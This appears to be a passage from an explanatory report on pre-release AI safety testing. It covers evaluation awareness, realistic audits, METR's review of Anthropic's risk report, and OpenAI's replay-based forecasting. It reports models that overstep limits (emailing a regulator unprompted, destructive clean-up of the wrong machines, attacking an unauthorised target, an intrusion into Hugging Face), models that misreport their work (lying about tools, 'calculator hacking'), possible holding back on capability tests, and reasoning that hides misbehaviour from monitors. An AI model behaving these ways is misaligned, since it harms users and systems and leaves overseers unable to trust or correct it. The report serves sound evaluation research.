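| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

DISH and critique refinement both helped, and combining them in coding audits worked best, but every result remained far below 50%. DISH's gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The figures for critique refinement may be somewhat inflated, because copies of the same model chose the most realistic drafts and then judged the finished audits.

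A variant of critique refinement shows that testers can't rely on a model's stated reasoning to determine whether it can tell a test from real use. With this variant, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for openly suspecting a test fell from 19% of the maximum to under 1%. But when a copy of the model compared the improved audits with real transcripts, it still ranked the real transcript as more realistic 89% of the time.

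Ahlqvist and colleagues build on several earlier attempts. Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that realistic instructions and tools made audits of two Claude models more convincing. They also had the auditor re-create harmless real sessions, which let them separate suspicion caused by a poor simulation from suspicion caused by the task. When Ahlqvist and colleagues did the same with 50 real coding sessions, neither method alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The simulated surroundings therefore still revealed the audit when the task was ordinary.

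Connor Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real instructions and tool definitions to copy. LURE replays a real session and adds the test question only at the end. Williams and colleagues let the new model answer real past conversations, with no test question at all. On all three of their measures, the rate of test awareness in these replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use, so by this standard replay is the most realistic method so far.

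### Is an unrecognised test representative?

An agent may not notice a test if nothing unusual happens in it. If the company gives the invoice agent 200 genuine, routine invoices, the agent will have little reason to suspect anything, but the company will not learn what it does when it finds a bank password. Adding unusual cases improves coverage but can make the test easier to recognize, which weakens the premise that the agent behaves the same way in testing as in deployment.

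In the experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, audits drifted away from the behaviour they were supposed to test as critique refinement made them more realistic. For GPT-5.5, the audits' score for keeping to the assignment fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In ordinary audits, much of this model's worrying behaviour consisted of drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, so the model raised its concerns through normal channels and its behaviour score improved.

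Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the realistic audits than in the ordinary ones. It refused harmful requests in the ordinary audits, where the harm was stated openly. In the realistic audits, it went along with harmful requests that came up gradually in routine work, often after its own reasoning had identified the problem. It may have become less careful because it no longer suspected a test, but the requests were also subtler, which could explain the change on its own. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to present the same request with and without the clues that reveal a test.

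Other work found less misbehaviour in realistic tests. Gram, a similar auditing system for Google's Gemini agents, measured almost no sabotage after its developers made the environment more realistic and reduced the nudges to misbehave. The earlier sabotage may have been a false alarm caused by heavy-handed prompting. But real users and attackers sometimes nudge agents to misbehave too, so a test without nudges doesn't represent all of deployment either.

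For some dangers, making the simulation more realistic may never be enough. An agent seldom gets a chance to copy itself to another computer or sabotage a competitor, so the opportunity itself suggests a test. Developers could instead aim for models that behave the same way whether or not they suspect a test. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published principles, and advises it to act as if the consequences may be real. Testers could check for this by adding obvious signs of a test to some runs and comparing the results. If behaviour doesn't change, the agent's awareness matters less, but only in the kinds of situation they tried.

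A test that the agent recognises can still be useful. If the invoice agent pays a fraudulent bill while it believes it is being watched, the company has found a real weakness. Recognition mainly undermines claims that the agent will not do something, which are usually the claims a safety case has to establish.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its own models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. One step in the argument is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this step with tests of the models' behaviour, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and an analysis of how it trained the current models. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

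METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring matters here because it covers real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

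METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes but none to their conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable, and will eventually stop applying. Limited capabilities can justify a low estimate of risk even when tests provide little evidence about how a model behaves unobserved. But this justification depends on the models having done their best when testers measured their capabilities, and a model that recognised those tests could have held back.

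## Can replaying real usage predict an agent's behaviour after release?

A replayed conversation gives a model few signs that it is being tested, because real people wrote the messages it is answering. Replays may also show how often a model will misbehave in use, which is the hardest kind of claim to support with simulation. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI turned replay into a forecasting method called deployment simulation and compared its forecasts with how ChatGPT's models behaved after release.

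### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose the company with the invoice agent wants to switch to a newer model. It could take a random sample of the emails its present agent has answered, have the new model answer them again, and count the mistakes. Williams and colleagues did much the same in five steps:

1. They picked user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, kept each conversation up to that message and deleted the rest.
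2. The new model wrote the next reply, in an environment built to resemble ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet.
4. The researchers fixed the instructions for a grader, itself a language model. The grader then checked each reply for every listed kind, and the resulting rates became the forecast.
5. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

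They simulated only one reply per conversation, because adding more turns had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

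The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing tool results and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for the answer.

The same grader produces both the forecast and the observed rate, so a close match shows only that the grader flagged about as many replies as expected. If it misses some kind of harm in both sets of conversations, the forecast will still look accurate.

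### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 comparisons between forecast and observed rates of misbehaviour, covering 20 kinds in each of three models. The correlation between the two rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, on which an error by a factor of two counts equally for common and rare behaviours. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

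The researchers also compared the method with an older one that OpenAI uses in its safety reports, which tests models on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered the nine kinds of disallowed content for which such prompts existed. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the older method in seven (54%).

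The difference comes from five cases. Three of them involved extremism. No model had failed any of the difficult prompts for that behaviour, so the older method could not predict a change in either direction. This is a weakness of hand-picked prompts, but five cases are too few to measure the size of simulation's advantage. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and the older method nine times.

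Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later audited a simulated release of that model. OpenAI could therefore have discovered the problem before the actual release. This result is promising, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

### Where the forecasts failed

A developer can also forecast without simulation, by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues expected their simulation-based forecast for GPT-5.4 to beat this assumption, but it did not. Their forecast was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, though its average score was slightly worse.

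The table shows some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

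The forecast accurately predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple. For calculator hacking, the observed rate was 21 times the forecast, while assuming no change would have been off by only about a factor of three.

These results also make the correlation of 0.91 less impressive. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change.

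Simulation did better where behaviour changed a lot. It beat the assumption of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most. But developers don't know before release which rates will change a lot, so they can't choose the better forecast for each behaviour.

Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. A developer that relied on them would have expected a safer model than the one it released.

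Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts in March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published results use these later forecasts, which came too late to inform the release. After seeing the outcomes, the team also found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268. With that mistake, simulation had appeared slightly better on average than assuming no change. The team reports all these versions, so readers can see how much the result depended on one number.

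### Was the replay wrong, or did people change?

A forecast can fail because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations after release.

Suppose a behaviour appears 20 times per 100,000 replies when GPT-5.4 answers old GPT-5.2 conversations, 30 times when it answers its own conversations in the replay, and 60 times in real use. The increase from 20 to 30 comes from the change in conversations. Apart from chance, the increase from 30 to 60 must come from the replay environment, because the model and the kind of conversations are the same. Comparing the replay and real-use rates for GPT-5.4's own conversations is in effect a paired test of the simulator.

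The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its errors, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the software generating the replies differed from ChatGPT's own, and say they have since fixed this. They found that errors from the replay environment can partly cancel other errors, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove the replay was realistic.

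A developer can make this check before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, gives the results for GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI therefore compared a simulated GPT-5.6 with a simulated GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel. They cancel only if the replay distorts both models' behaviour in the same way.

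Changes in usage are harder to correct for. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. This suggests that developers should replay the most recent conversations they have, although some of the variation may be due to changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks.

### Coding agents and imitation tools

Coding agents are harder to replay because they also act. An agent may open files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one job, and the result of each action depends on the state of the computer at that moment. Engineers can seldom restore that state exactly. They also can't let an unreleased agent work on live systems, because the agent could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

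Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. When the agent asked to open a file, this tool simulator wrote what the computer would have returned. The researchers gave it four sources of information:

- the record of the original job, so that it could give the same response to the same request and reproduce failures such as a lost connection;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands;
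- a database of requests and responses from other jobs;
- read-only access to network services.

They tried this on about 120,000 coding jobs by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 replacing GPT-5.4 as the agent. To measure realism, they showed a judge model the start of a job and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of the extra information. When the simulator had all four sources, that rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

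That figure depends on the judge. In OpenAI's later safety reports, the judge was the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and it chose the simulated version over the real one about 42% of the time. That is still far more often than judges chose the audits that Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make more realistic. But those judges compared whole invented conversations with unrelated real ones, whereas OpenAI's judge compared two endings to the same real job.

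A simulated response can also look real and still be wrong. The tool simulator might return a believable list of files that leaves out the one containing a password, so the agent would never have the chance to use it. Comparing how often the agent misbehaves in replay and in real use is more informative than checking whether responses look real. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own jobs, the two rates roughly matched.

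Replay is least reliable when the new agent does something the old one did not, which is when developers most need it. If the new invoice agent tries to log in to the bank and the old one never did, the record contains no response from the bank, so the tool simulator has to invent one.

The best evidence that replay works for agents comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used replay to forecast that this model would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and then saw increases similar in size to the forecast when it monitored real use by its employees. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran destructive clean-up on three others. The test was not completely independent, because some of the replayed jobs came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

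The next forecast is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 replayed coding jobs. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's jobs and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. But the monitor relies on a model's written reasoning, and the same document reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. The monitor may therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which could explain some of the reduction.

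### A failure once in ten million conversations

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations. The chance that a random sample of one million contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

The developer would therefore have about a 90% chance of seeing no such failures before release. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten of them daily. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one before release, the developer would have to replay about 30 million conversations.

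The grader would also have to recognise the failure. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, a million replays will produce about ten false flags and, on average, 0.1 real cases. People would have to check every flag and would usually find no real failure. OpenAI does not expect its method, as tested, to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

Researchers are working on other ways to estimate such low rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which take too much computation to estimate by ordinary sampling. Importance sampling can help by replaying risky conversations more often, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

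That paper builds on a method that can forecast failures even if none occur in testing. Researchers score how close each test input comes to causing a failure, for instance by the probability of a harmful response. They then extend the trend in the highest scores to the much larger number of inputs expected in deployment. The paper proposes training models to make these forecasts more accurate. But the forecasts can still be wrong if people send the released model a rare kind of input that is missing from the test set.

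### Old conversations and new affordances

Old conversations contain only what people asked of the old model, given the tools it had. If the invoice agent has answered emails for two years with three tools, those emails won't show what a new version would do with a browser and saved passwords. Engineers could add a browser to the replay, but the emails still wouldn't include requests to pay a bill, because the finance manager knew the old agent couldn't do it. She may ask the new agent to pay bills every day.

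Williams and colleagues tested the method on successive versions of the same product, which people used in similar ways. They warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's affordances. Replaying more old conversations, or choosing the riskiest ones, would not help, because none of them contain the new situations that such a change creates.

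In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI, extremely difficult problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym were central to the incident. Employees' ordinary coding jobs would rarely put an agent in that position, so a sample of those jobs can miss this kind of behaviour.

OpenAI then built a test for this kind of behaviour. It gave agents the hardest ExploitGym problems and placed a second target nearby that they had no permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. Developers need staged tests like this one for situations that are rare or absent in their records, even though a model may recognise them as tests.

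Some situations may be impossible to replay or stage. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Vojta argues that powerful AI systems will meet high-stakes opportunities that would be too expensive to set up as a test. For example, a developer can't give an agent real control of a power grid to see what it does, and no old conversation will contain that situation.

### Who can check the forecasts?

OpenAI holds both the conversations needed to make these forecasts and the records needed to check them. No outside group appears to have replicated the results. There has been little outside comment, although the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the shift from difficult prompts towards actual use.

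Outsiders can at least run the method on public data. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older ChatGPT models, which people could use for free in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. They correctly predicted from WildChat which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

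In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. Errors were around 37 times larger for the six behaviours closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains little work of that kind. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

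Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because this is hard to detect without seeing the reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that Anthropic researchers had also audited with Petri, the two rankings were almost identical. This agreement might mean that ordinary chats also reveal something about dangerous behaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that both methods may mainly measure common faults such as made-up facts. The grader was an OpenAI model and may have favoured other OpenAI models, although a second OpenAI model produced nearly the same ranking. For the other companies' models, nobody has compared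 WildChat results with behaviour in real use.

Public data therefore let outsiders make a rough forecast, but only the developer can check it. OpenAI published estimates for GPT-5.5 based on replayed GPT-5.4 conversations, but could not fairly compare them with the outcome because it had changed its method too much by the time it released GPT-5.6. It says it will prioritise such comparisons in future. An independent auditor could make the check more convincing by storing the forecast and the grader's instructions before the release, then running the same grader on a random sample of real conversations afterwards.
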